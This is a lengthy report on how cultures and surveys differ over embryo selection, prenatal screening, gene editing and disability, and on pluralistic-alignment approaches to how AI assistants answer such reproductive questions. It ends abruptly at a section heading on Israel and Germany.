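# Cross-cultural disagreement about genetic selection and disability, and how AI assistants should advise on it

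## The question, the technologies and the terms

Genetic selection means using a genetic test to choose which embryo to implant or whether to continue a pregnancy. People disagree about it between countries and religions, and often within the same family. Some consider it ordinary parental care. Others object to discarding embryos or ending pregnancies at all, or see the choice as a judgement on people who already live with the condition. These differences reflect a disagreement about disability itself, which many people regard as a harm to avoid and many others as a way of living that societies accommodate badly. People with all of these views now bring questions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and developers have to decide how their assistants should reply.

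Three questions give an idea of the range:

1. A couple going through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) have five embryos. They ask whether to order IQ predictions and which embryo to transfer.
2. A pregnant woman has had a blood screening whose result suggests Down syndrome. She asks what she should do.
3. A Deaf couple ask whether to choose an embryo that will be deaf. (The capital letter marks people who belong to a signing community with its own language and culture.)

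More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In a June 2026 survey for the Pew Research Center, 34% of US adults said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 18% said they use them for health information they are uncomfortable talking about (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). All three questions above could involve information of that kind. These figures don't separate out reproductive questions, so we don't know how many people ask about embryos or prenatal tests.

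### From embryo testing to gene editing

In IVF, doctors give a woman hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, collect the eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and then transfer an embryo to the uterus or freeze it for later. Because the embryos spend days in the laboratory, they can be tested. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024), a review supported by the European fertility specialists' society ESHRE, describes the usual procedure. Five to seven days after fertilisation, embryologists remove a few cells from the embryo's outer layer, and a laboratory examines the cells' DNA.

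The established use of this biopsy is to look for single-gene conditions, such as cystic fibrosis. If each parent carries one faulty copy of the gene, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both and developing the disease, and the clinic can transfer an embryo that hasn't inherited both. Laboratories also count chromosomes, which reveals the extra chromosome 21 that causes Down syndrome. Single-gene testing also applies to the Deaf couple's question, because many forms of inherited deafness result from a variant in one gene. The laboratory work is the same whether a couple wants to avoid a deaf embryo or choose one. But they have a choice only if their embryos differ. Two parents who are deaf because each has two faulty copies of the same recessive gene will have only deaf children.

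IQ is another matter. Like height, heart disease and most common illnesses, it depends on hundreds or thousands of places in the genome and on a great deal besides genes. Polygenic embryo screening tries to predict such traits with a score. Researchers first compare the genomes of very large numbers of adults and estimate how strongly each common variant goes with the trait. The laboratory then computes for each embryo

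$$S = \sum_i \beta_i n_i$$

where $n_i$ is the number of copies of variant $i$ that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2) and $\beta_i$ is the estimated effect of one copy. A high score for a disease means a higher chance of it than average, which is a good deal less than a diagnosis. The parents also need a rule for turning scores into a choice. Capalbo and colleagues describe several: take the embryo with the lowest average risk across diseases, weight some diseases more than others, or exclude the high-risk embryos and pick at random among the rest. Different rules can select different embryos from the same five.

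Polygenic scores are less accurate for comparing one couple's embryos than for comparing unrelated adults. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents polygenic screening as the natural extension of two well-validated technologies, embryo testing and the prediction of traits in adults. But as Capalbo and colleagues point out, the scores partly pick up differences between families, including the environment that parents provide, and these don't help distinguish between embryos that are all siblings. Most of the underlying studies also drew on people of European ancestry, so the scores are less accurate for everyone else, particularly people of African ancestry. An assistant with users all over the world therefore cannot describe the test's accuracy in the same way to all of them.

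Companies already sell polygenic embryo screening. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes three American sellers. Orchid Health predicts only health risks, Herasight also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics includes eye colour, acne and left-handedness. Prices reach $50,000, not including IVF. The companies say they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and carefully validated their estimates. But the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics holds that the science cannot yet produce reliable estimates, and Capalbo and colleagues concluded in 2024 that clinics should offer polygenic screening only within research. The couple with five embryos can still buy an IQ prediction in the United States, though the law may stop them elsewhere, as it does in Singapore.

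For the woman in the second question, who is already pregnant, the important distinction is between screening and diagnosis. Screening estimates the chance that the fetus has a condition. In the newer kind of blood screening, a laboratory analyses DNA fragments in the mother's blood, some of which come from the placenta. A surplus of fragments from chromosome 21 makes Down syndrome more likely. A screening result that "suggests" Down syndrome can be a false alarm, and how often this happens depends on the woman's age and the test. For a diagnosis, a doctor takes a little placental tissue (chorionic villus sampling) or some of the fluid around the fetus (amniocentesis), and a laboratory examines the chromosomes directly. Both procedures carry a small risk of miscarriage, so doctors usually screen first. Screening and diagnosis are both routine care in many countries.

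Embryo gene editing would go further than any of this, because it changes an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among the embryos a couple has. One tool for doing this is CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts the genome at a chosen place. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, and a court later sent him to prison. In 2026 embryo editing has investors but is still a proposal rather than a service. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing its technology for repairing disease-causing genes and hopes to prove that the potential benefits outweigh the risks.

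### Disability, treatment and enhancement

People throughout the dispute draw on two models of disability. In the medical model, disability is an impairment of a person's body or mind that medicine should prevent, cure or reduce. The social model, which British disabled activists developed in the 1970s, separates impairment from disability, meaning the disadvantage that other people add when they build stairs, refuse jobs or fail to provide interpreters. A deaf child lacks a sense according to the medical model, but mainly lacks captions and teachers who sign according to the social model. Few people hold either model in a pure form, since chronic pain would persist even in a well-designed city and a hearing aid does nothing about an employer's prejudice. An AI assistant can still adopt one of the models through word choice alone. For example, "the risk of Down syndrome" presents the condition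 as bad more than "the chance of Down syndrome" does.

Enhancement means selecting or altering genes to raise a trait above what health requires, so its meaning depends on how health is defined. Haining, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, told their survey respondents that medical traits relate to a person's health and potential medical conditions, while non-medical ones include cognitive ability, creativity, height and appearance. That division works for a questionnaire but is harder to apply to a child who will be very short, since the cause may be a treatable hormone deficiency or simply short parents. One Herasight client told NPR that he wanted both to lower his child's risk of Alzheimer's disease and to have the smartest children possible, and he bought the same service for both purposes. An opinion piece in Live Science (2026) accepts that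 it is hard to argue against embryo selection for parents with schizophrenia or Crohn's disease, but warns that without regulation such screening could open the way to selection for intelligence, athleticism or skin tone. Deafness does not fit the division between medical and non-medical traits at all, because a doctor may regard choosing a deaf embryo as choosing an impairment, while the couple may regard it as choosing a child who will share their language.

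### Alignment, and three ways of being pluralistic

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, but people's values differ. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, defines pluralistic alignment as aligning AI systems with diverse human values, perspectives and preferences. Developers commonly train a model by asking people which of several answers they prefer and rewarding the model for producing answers like those they chose. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this fits the model to an average preference and treats the variation around it as noise. An average preference doesn't help the woman with the screening result, because her only options are to continue the pregnancy or end it.

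Their paper sets out three ways in which a model could be pluralistic instead. Each would give her a different reply.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified or if an overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic reply contains all the reasonable answers. For the woman, these would include having a diagnostic test before deciding anything, declining further tests and continuing the pregnancy, and ending it if a diagnosis confirms the result, each with the reasons people give for it. The reply should state the difference between screening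 and diagnosis as fact, because that question has a correct answer. The weakness of this mode is that somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a specified perspective. Suppose the woman adds that she is Catholic and will not consider an abortion. The model can then leave out that option and discuss whether a diagnosis would still be useful to her, for instance because many babies with Down syndrome have heart defects that need early care. If she had mentioned only her religion, an assistant that inferred her view of abortion from it would have been stereotyping her. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this danger when the attributes used for steering are too broad. Developers also have to decide which perspectives a user may request.

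Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) gives a clinical example in which physicians split 55–45 between two recommendations, and the model's recommendations should split in roughly the same way. Applied to the woman's question, the assistant would advise some women to continue and others to end the pregnancy, in proportion to opinion in the reference population. That makes sense for simulating a survey, the kind of use Sorensen and colleagues had in mind, but it would leave the advice any one woman receives to chance. She might well want to know how others in her position have chosen, and an assistant can tell her those proportions without using them to pick its recommendation at random.

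Wu and Bodhwani (2026) insist in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that any claim to have matched or covered human opinion also needs a reference group. For the Down syndrome question, the group might be all adults in a country, women who have received such a result, or parents of children with the condition, and there is no reason to expect these groups to agree. Wu and Bodhwani use a hypothetical example to show that an overall match can hide large errors about each group. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group would continue the pregnancy, a model that swaps the two figures still predicts 50% overall, which is correct for the whole population but wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. In the literature they reviewed, up to October 2026, they found four works that met their criteria for Overton pluralism with a general population as the reference, and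 none that used a particular country or subgroup. This gap matters here because the disagreement is between cultures.

### Default, localization and deference

A developer must also settle where the value judgement in a reply comes from, and there are three main approaches.

The default is what the assistant says when it knows nothing about the asker's values or location. Every assistant has one, because a woman who types a single sentence about her blood test reveals neither. A default may recommend something or lay out the range of reasonable answers. It matters because millions of people who consult one model may all hear the same opinion, whereas a patient who consults several doctors may well hear several. Chandak and colleagues put 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 physicians and to 12 language models, asking each model ten times. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option got more than 70% of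 the physicians' votes, yet 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The format forced a choice between two options, but an assistant in ordinary use can decline to choose. Newer models have also replaced some of those tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Localization means changing the answer according to the asker's country, language, law or culture. An assistant can adapt the facts it gives, for example by telling the woman how late in pregnancy her country permits abortion. Adapting the values behind its advice is quite different. If it leans toward continuing the pregnancy because most people in her country would approve, it assumes that she shares their values.

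Deference means leaving the value judgement to someone else, usually the person asking but sometimes a clinician, a community or the law. Genetic counsellors have long practised a version of it called non-directive counselling, the norm of informing and supporting a client without recommending a choice. An assistant that deferred to the Deaf couple would explain what the embryo test can establish and leave the decision to them. Deferring to a clinic that refuses to transfer embryos it expects to be deaf would lead to the opposite outcome, so a developer who instructs an assistant to defer also needs to specify whom it should defer to.

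## What surveys show about genetic selection and enhancement

Researchers have surveyed the public about genetic technologies since the 1980s. Some researchers ask whether a practice is moral, while others ask whether the law should allow it or whether respondents would use it themselves. The same population can answer these questions quite differently, so anyone who wants an assistant to reflect public opinion has to decide which answers to use.

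### Wanting the information and using it

Earlier surveys mostly did not separate whether people want genetic information about their embryos from what they do once they have it. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026) studied the two questions separately in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*. They recruited 1,467 US adults, with quotas to match the national population. One group of 735 said whether they would test embryos for each of four attributes if they were having fertility treatment. The other 732 received genetic information about pairs of embryos and chose between them. The figures below come from the Uehiro Oxford Institute's press release on the study, *People say they would not want to test embryos*. The right-hand column shows how much less often participants chose an embryo with an above-average chance of the attribute than one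 with an average chance.

| Attribute | Would test for it | Picked less often by |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

Average willingness to test was higher for the medical conditions than for the non-medical traits, but only because of heart disease. Fewer people would test for vision impairment than for low IQ or antisocial behaviour. When participants chose between embryos, antisocial behaviour rose to second, close behind heart disease, and vision impairment influenced their choices far less than any other condition or trait. The researchers repeated the study with 623 adults in China and found the same pattern, with slightly larger gaps.

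Edmond Awad, who led the study, attributes the difference between the groups to what psychologists call deliberate ignorance, choosing not to learn something that would affect one's decision. He argues that people are uneasy about asking for such information but act on it once they have it. The design supports this only indirectly, because different people answered the two questions, so the study never observed anyone declining information and then using it. A forced choice also makes a slight preference look like a definite one. The press release's title overstates the result, since 65% of the first group said they *would* test for low IQ. The study better supports the finding that the label "medical" is a poor predictor of which attributes people act on.

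The scenarios were hypothetical and covered only four attributes. They presented every attribute in the same simple format, which made predictions of differences in cognitive ability between siblings look much stronger than they are. The senior author, Julian Savulescu, has a stake in the argument because he proposed procreative beneficence, the view that parents have moral reason to select the child expected to have the best life. But the journal accepted the hypotheses and analysis plan before the team collected any data, and the team reports that two of its seven hypotheses failed.

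Dominic Wilkinson suggests that prospective parents think less about what they wish to know and more about what information would change their decision. Before the couple with five embryos pay for IQ predictions, an assistant could ask which embryo they would transfer if the one with the highest predicted IQ also had the highest risk of heart disease. The question doesn't favour either answer, and answering it may help them realise that they don't want the test, or that they want it more than they had admitted.

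### Four European countries in 2026

In February 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 8,688 people aged 16 to 75 online in the UK, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy. *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026) presents the results for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that works to widen choices for people with infertility or genetic conditions. None of the 14 questions dealt with polygenic screening or intelligence. The question closest to choosing a non-medical trait was whether private fertility patients should be able to choose their child's sex out of personal preference.

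| Support / oppose | UK | Netherlands | Spain | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing embryos to eliminate a severe condition, such as cystic fibrosis | 52% / 16% | 55% / 22% | 53% / 12% | 46% / 18% |
| Editing embryos to eliminate a common, manageable condition, such as asthma | 39% / 25% | 44% / 30% | 45% / 16% | 37% / 23% |
| Letting private patients choose their child's sex | 26% / 59% | 18% / 72% | 32% / 47% | 22% / 55% |

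Support for editing is 8 to 13 points lower for asthma than for cystic fibrosis, so people distinguish between diseases as well as between disease and other traits. None of these countries is simply permissive or strict. The Dutch, for example, gave the highest support for editing against severe conditions but were by far the most opposed to sex selection. Dutch women opposed it more than Dutch men did, by 82% to 63%. In the UK and the Netherlands, younger people were more likely than older people to accept sex selection.

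All four countries prohibit sex selection for personal preference and the transfer of edited embryos. Public opinion is therefore in line with the law on sex selection but much more permissive than the law on edited embryos. In every country, slightly more people supported editing embryos to prevent a severe condition in a child than supported editing them purely for research. The charity calls this a conundrum, because the research would have to come first. Presumably respondents were thinking more about a healthy child than about the research required.

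### Singapore and the United States

Two surveys with nearly the same questions provide the best comparison between countries on embryo selection for educational success. In *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 6,823 Americans in January 2022. Haining and colleagues used an adapted version of the questionnaire to survey 1,438 Singaporeans in October 2023. Each respondent considered one of three services: polygenic embryo screening, gene editing, or, as a non-genetic benchmark, a preparation course for university admission tests.

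Respondents said whether their service was morally acceptable, morally wrong or not a moral issue, and how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to use it to improve a child's chance of attending a top-100 university. The researchers told them that the service was free and would raise this chance from 3% to 5%. For the two genetic services, respondents were also told to assume that they were already having IVF and that the procedure was safe.

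| Polygenic embryo screening | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 40% | 27% |
| Not a moral issue | 28% | 30% |
| Morally wrong | 20% | 17% |
| Not sure | 13% | 25% |
| Average likelihood of using it | 57% | 43% |
| More than 50% likely to use it | 58% | 38% |

Singaporeans were clearly more willing to use the service. The true gap is probably a little larger than the table suggests, because Haining and colleagues told all their respondents that 10% of people already used it, whereas Meyer and colleagues told half of theirs 10% and the other half 90%. The higher figure raised Americans' average willingness by 5 points, so counting only the respondents who heard 10% would put the Americans at about 40 or 41%.

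The moral difference is much less clear. Haining and colleagues report greater moral acceptance of embryo screening in Singapore. More Singaporeans than Americans did call it acceptable, but slightly more also called it wrong. The main difference is that twice as many Americans were unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer, about 77% in both countries had no moral objection.

Haining and colleagues attribute the differences to culture, in particular Confucian values and intense, achievement-focused parenting. If that were the whole explanation, Singaporeans should also have been much keener on preparation courses, but the average likelihood of using one was 71% in Singapore and 69% in the United States. The share of people who put their likelihood above 50% differed more, at 78% in Singapore and 68% in the United States, but that gap is half the size of the one for embryo screening.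 Americans therefore seem more troubled than Singaporeans by something about the genetic service itself.

Within Singapore, the average likelihood of using embryo screening was 70% among Malays, 57% among Chinese and 40% among Indians. That 30-point range is about twice the gap between the two countries. The figures for Malays and Indians are uncertain, though. Only 458 people answered the embryo-screening questions. A group that size would include about 62 Malays and 41 Indians if it mirrored the population, but the researchers say the panel had too few of both and they had to weight the answers. Everyone on the panel was also a frequent internet user who could read English.

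### Malays in Singapore and Muslim students in Malaysia

Most Singaporean Malays are Muslim, so their high figure seems at odds with a survey from neighbouring Malaysia. In *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, Muhsin, Akbar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 575 Muslim undergraduates at the International Islamic University Malaysia in early 2025. Of these students, 54.8% disapproved of choosing embryos for traits such as intelligence or appearance, 20.5% approved and the rest were neutral.

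Differences between the samples explain part of the contrast. The students take compulsory courses in Islamic ethics at a university that builds Islamic perspectives into its teaching. Before filling in the questionnaire, they also received a short briefing on the technologies and their possible ethical and legal implications in Islam. The Singaporean Malays belonged to a general panel of adults and received no religious briefing. Muhsin and colleagues warn against generalising from the students to all Malaysian Muslims.

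The questions also differed greatly. The Singaporeans estimated how likely they were to use a free, safe service that would help a child get into a good university. The Malaysian students judged whether selection for intelligence, height or skin colour was "OK" "even when there is no health reason", and the example was picking an embryo with genes for high IQ "instead of just letting nature decide". The first question puts people in a parent's position, while the wording of the second comes close to suggesting that selection interferes with nature. The same person could disapprove of selection when asked the Malaysian question and still say they were likely to use the service in the Singaporean one. Indeed, 37.7% of the students said they would feel social pressure to use such technologies if friends and relatives did.

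In both surveys, Muslims objected more to editing embryos than to selecting them. Singaporean Malays' average willingness was 70% for screening but 35% for editing, and opposition among the students was 54.8% for selection and 69.2% for editing. Many students said that humans have no authority to alter Allah's creation, and some quoted verses from the Qur'an. Haining and colleagues suggest that selection may seem more acceptable because it changes nothing in the embryo. They add that Malays, a marginalised minority in Singapore, may also be interested in screening for a non-religious reason, as a way to improve their children's prospects. An assistant that used "Muslim" to predict a user's view of embryo selection would overlook both the difference between selection and editing and the possible influence of non-religious motives.

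Of the students, 65.7% wanted the government to ban technologies like gene editing for Muslims if these conflict with Islamic law, and 64.5% thought it would be fair to have different rules for Muslims and non-Muslims. Many of them evidently did not regard their own religious objection as binding on everyone.

### Twenty publics in 2019 and 2020

*Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* (Funk, Tyson and colleagues, 2020) reports the broadest recent survey, conducted for the Pew Research Center. It sampled representative groups of adults in 20 places in Europe, the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region between October 2019 and March 2020. The survey covered gene editing but not embryo selection. Across the 20 publics, a median of 70% considered it appropriate to change a baby's genetic characteristics to treat a serious disease present at birth. The median was 60% for reducing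 the risk of a serious disease later in life and 14% for making the baby more intelligent, which a median of 82% called a misuse of technology.

India is the notable exception. *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing* (Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues, 2022) cites Funk and colleagues' Pew survey as finding 64% support in India for editing babies to be more intelligent, while 86% in Japan called it a misuse. Funk and colleagues highlight a different figure, the 56% of Indian adults who consider scientific research on gene editing appropriate, which was the only majority among the 20 publics. India's high support for enhancement predates the Pew survey. *What do people think about genetic engineering* (Ramos, Almeida and Olsson, 2023) reviewed 53 surveys on the genetic modification of humans and animals, published between 1987 and 2020. In surveys from before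 2012, about seven in ten people in India and Thailand approved of heritable changes to raise intelligence, compared with two or three in ten in Australia, Japan and New Zealand.

The Pew data also show that people of the same religion hold different opinions in different countries. In India, 57% of Hindus and 59% of Muslims considered gene-editing research appropriate, but Muslims in Malaysia tended to disapprove of it. In the United States, 47% of people without a religion accepted such research, compared with 21% of Christians. In the Czech Republic, both Christians and people without a religion were more negative than positive about it.

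These answers are now almost seven years old, and opinion on reproductive technology can change fast. Meyer and colleagues note that most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 poll, but more than 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born.

### How the question shapes the answer

Some of the largest differences between surveys come from their questionnaires. The clearest evidence is from the United States. For *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) showed people an animated introduction and sample embryo reports before questioning them, and analysed only the answers of the 1,435 who passed a comprehension check. Of these, 72% approved of polygenic embryo screening.

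**Medical and non-medical traits.** Approval depends on the purpose of selection, which that 72% does not show. When Furrer and colleagues asked about selecting embryos, 77% approved for physical health conditions and 72% for psychiatric ones, but only 36% for behavioural traits and 30% for physical traits. Approval rose in every category if the parents' purpose was to prepare for the child, reaching 84% for physical conditions and 47% for behavioural traits. A figure that combines these categories is hard to interpret. Meyer and colleagues asked a moral question about embryo screening for "medical and nonmedical traits" together, and 58% had no objection. (The table's rounded figures add up to 57%.) We cannot tell from this figure how many would object to selection for IQ alone. For the same reason, Haining and colleagues go too far when they conclude that only 20% of Singaporeans consider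 screening *for educational attainment* morally wrong.

**Avoiding low IQ and seeking high IQ.** In the study by Awad and colleagues, 65% of respondents would test embryos for low IQ, while only 37% in the survey by Furrer and colleagues approved of screening embryos for intelligence. Awad and colleagues note that earlier researchers had asked about selecting for high IQ, and that this difference in wording may explain much of the higher support they found. It can't explain the whole gap, because Awad and colleagues asked whether people would use the test themselves, and Furrer and colleagues asked whether they approved of the practice. The two wordings also describe different choices. For the couple with five embryos, avoiding the lowest IQ score rules out one embryo, while seeking the highest rules out four. An assistant that speaks of "lowering the risk of low IQ" may get a warmer reaction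 than one that speaks of "choosing the smartest embryo", even when the test is the same.

Furrer and colleagues also ran an experiment with a separate group of 192 people. All of them rated 13 possible concerns about polygenic screening, such as false expectations, eugenics and inequality, but half did so at the start and half at the end. Approval was 43% among those who saw the concerns first and 71% among those who saw them last. Those who saw them first were much more likely to be uncertain (43% versus 19%) but only slightly more likely to disapprove (14% versus 10%). Both groups were about equally worried by the concerns, so many people seem to share these worries but not think of them until somebody brings them up. The experiment was small, and some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected. Still, it suggests that the order of an assistant's answer can influence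 a user, even if every sentence is accurate and balanced.

Hearing what other people do has a smaller effect. Meyer and colleagues found a modest 5-point rise when they told respondents that 90% of people use embryo screening rather than 10%. Still, an assistant that reports how others have chosen should expect some users to move towards the majority.

**"Don't know".** In the Pew survey, telephone interviewers asked Spaniards whether editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease was appropriate or a misuse, and 88% said appropriate and 8% said misuse. Six years later, in the European survey by Ipsos, only 53% supported editing embryos to eliminate a severe condition, but just 12% were opposed. The remaining 35% chose "neither support nor oppose" or "don't know", or preferred not to answer.

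Excluding undecided people can also change how countries rank. The Netherlands has the highest support for editing against severe conditions among all respondents, but among those who took a side, Spain leads with about 82%, and the Netherlands is level with Italy at about 71%. A developer who discards the "don't know" answers before training or testing a model would lose the fact that up to a third of the public has no settled view.

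**Deliberation.** Capalbo and colleagues warn that high approval in surveys may reflect first impressions instead of considered judgements. One remedy is to let people learn about the subject and discuss it before they answer. In South Africa, Thaldar and colleagues recruited people through Facebook, gave them an entrance exam, and then selected 29 for a diverse citizens' panel. The panel met online on three evenings to discuss whether the law should let parents edit embryos, assuming that editing was safe and effective. Facilitators encouraged consensus without forcing it. Participants voted a week before the meetings, after each discussion, and a week after the last one.

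Support for allowing editing without conditions rose from 65% to 93% for serious heritable diseases, from 45% to 79% for Down syndrome, and from 38% to 59% for immunity to tuberculosis, a leading cause of death in South Africa. Participants repeatedly mentioned the burden of tuberculosis and HIV on the country, which most Europeans would be unlikely to think of. A small majority opposed editing for immunity to colds. Clear majorities rejected editing for intelligence, athletic ability, personality or appearance, and the discussions did not significantly change those votes, though some participants argued that higher intelligence could benefit society.

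The rise for Down syndrome amounts to ten of the 29 participants. The panelists were volunteers willing to study genome editing, and Thaldar and colleagues did not intend them to represent the population. The study is useful mainly for the reasons participants gave, but it also provides a check on the experiment by Furrer and colleagues, in which thinking about the concerns first reduced approval. In South Africa, three evenings of discussion increased approval for preventing disease. More reflection doesn't push opinion in a fixed direction, so an assistant's designers can't assume that informed users would become more or less cautious.

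### Common ground, divisions and the preference to track

Almost everywhere, people accept genetic intervention against serious disease more readily than intervention to raise intelligence. Ramos and colleagues found the same general pattern in the surveys about humans that they reviewed, although they found that many of the researchers had reported their methods poorly. Smaller studies have had similar results. *A qualitative study of women and partners from Lebanon and Quebec* found in interviews that participants from the two places held very similar views about using prenatal tests for non-medical purposes. People also tend to be more comfortable with selecting embryos than with editing them, at least in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia, where researchers asked about both.

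Countries differ most over enhancement, with India at one end and Japan near the other, and over how many people are undecided. Differences within a country can be at least as large as those between countries. Among religious people in Australia, 57% of those who considered their religion very important accepted gene editing to treat a disease at birth, compared with 75% of those to whom it mattered less. In Sweden, younger adults were twice as likely as older ones to accept gene-editing research.

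Suppose a developer wants an assistant's reply to the couple with five embryos to reflect what the American public prefers. The reply could depend on how the developer defines preference. If it means approval of the practice, only 37% approve of screening for intelligence, so the assistant might discourage the test. If it means legal permission, 77% in the survey by Furrer and colleagues would vote to allow polygenic screening. If it means willingness to use screening themselves, the average is 43% when the purpose is university admission, which hardly supports advice either way. If it means what people do with genetic information once they have it, the assistant might help the couple use IQ scores alongside disease risks.

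Questions about willingness to use a test and about choosing between embryos come closest to the decision the couple face. But the respondents were only imagining IVF, and their responses cannot show what this couple want. Questions about approval and voting intentions concern what other people may do, so they are more relevant to a legislator. The surveys can help establish which answers have enough support to count as reasonable for Overton pluralism. By that standard, ordering an IQ prediction and refusing one are both reasonable choices in the United States and Singapore, and an assistant that treated either as beyond discussion would be at odds with a large part of the public.

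Hardly any of these researchers asked how someone should advise prospective parents, which is the question an assistant's designers most need answered. *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy* is an exception. It describes an online survey with a thought experiment about embryos at risk of microcephaly (an abnormally small head), deafness or a low-normal IQ. On average, 41% of respondents chose the most popular answer, which was to tell the parents that a test exists. Another 26% wanted the embryos tested and the parents advised not to implant affected ones, and 6% would have kept the test from them. The respondents were educated volunteers, so these percentages don't describe any country's population.

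## What surveys show about disability, and what disabled people say

The surveys described so far were about technologies, so we can learn little from them about whether people think a disabled life is a worse one, or how they expect selection to affect people who are already disabled. For that we need other surveys and disabled people's own answers, which often differ from what doctors and the public assume.

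### What the public expects to happen

*Public views on genetics, genomics and gene editing* (Hanson, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports a telephone survey of about 1,000 adults in each of 11 countries. The polling company Kantar conducted it in March and April 2019 for SIENNA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of new technologies. Interviewers asked people to suppose that more and more women end pregnancies because of a genetic test, and to say how likely it was that disabled people would then be less accepted in society. On average, 67% thought it likely and 29% unlikely. The share who thought it likely ranged from 53% in Poland to 75% in South Africa, with Germany at 67% and the United States at 69%. An average of 79% expected parents to feel pressure to test if testing became more common.

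These answers are predictions, not opinions on whether testing or abortion is right. A woman who would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome may still expect such decisions to make society less accepting of disabled people, while an opponent of abortion may expect society to go on accepting them. South Africa, for example, had the highest share of people predicting less acceptance and also the highest share, again 75%, who wanted all babies to have their genes analysed at birth. The prediction is also separate from the expressivist objection, which claims that selecting against a disability sends a demeaning message, because a message can be demeaning even if nobody's behaviour changes. A developer who used the 67% as evidence that the public opposes selective abortion would be misreading it.

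The survey has weaknesses too. Between 2% and 8% of the people Kantar tried to reach took part, and the section on genetics took about six minutes. Just before the question, interviewers described Down syndrome as a genetic disease, a term that favors one view of the condition.

### How genetics professionals differ

Many prospective parents first hear about a condition from a professional, so professionals' attitudes also matter. The sociologist Dorothy Wertz and her colleague John Fletcher ran the largest international survey of them between 1994 and 1996. *Results of a 37-Nation Survey of Geneticists' Ethical Views* (Wertz, 2000) reports that 2,903 geneticists and genetic counsellors replied, 63% of those invited. Most thought that society would never provide enough support for people with disabilities, and that some effects of disability would remain even with the best support. Few agreed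 that people with severe disabilities make society richer and more varied. Yet in most countries, including China, a majority supported disabled people's right to become parents even if their children would inherit the disability.

The professionals differed greatly over how to advise a pregnant woman. Kearney (2023), in *Abortion and directive genetic counseling*, reanalysed their answers about Down syndrome, severe open spina bifida and Huntington's disease, which usually begins in middle age. The table shows the average share who said they would counsel without steering the patient, and Kearney's classification of attitudes to abortion in each country at the time.

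| Country | Would not steer | Survey respondents | Abortion in the mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2% | 252 | Broadly accepted |
| Peru | 7% | 14 | Broadly rejected |
| India | 16% | 23 | Broadly accepted |
| Israel | 30% | 23 | Broadly accepted |
| Poland | 42% | 151 | Polarised since 1989 |
| Japan | 48% | 113 | Broadly accepted |
| Germany | 63% | 255 | Polarised |
| United Kingdom | 78% | 102 | Contentious |
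| United States | 81% | 1,084 | Polarised |

Kearney argues that counsellors' neutrality depends on whether their country is divided over abortion. Where abortion is controversial, a counsellor who gives advice in either direction risks losing professional standing, so neutrality is safer. Where there is a consensus for or against abortion, advice is less risky. Poland had only recently become divided, and most of its counsellors had trained when abortion was freely available, which may explain its middle position. The pattern is strong, but it depends on Kearney's own judgement of each country's politics, and several national samples are tiny.

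*Eugenics Is Alive and Well* (Wertz, 1998) describes non-directive counselling as an "aberration" of English-speaking countries. Elsewhere, professionals steered patients mostly by deliberately slanting information, more often towards ending the pregnancy than continuing it. Wertz objected that patients don't expect experts to present biased information as fact, and that a counsellor who wants to give advice should do so openly. The same objection would apply to an AI assistant that discussed Down syndrome in a neutral tone but chose facts that favoured one decision.

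These figures are 30 years old and should not be used as a guide to what a counsellor in Beijing or Lima would say now. China then had its one-child policy, and Wertz had already seen a trend towards respecting patients' wishes since a smaller survey in the mid-1980s. Some directive habits have lasted, though. *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, a later study of Polish clinical geneticists, found that slightly more than a quarter opposed invasive testing for women who want to know about the fetus's health but would not end the pregnancy under any circumstances. Refusing the test would deny a diagnosis to a woman who wants one to prepare.

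### Israel and Germany

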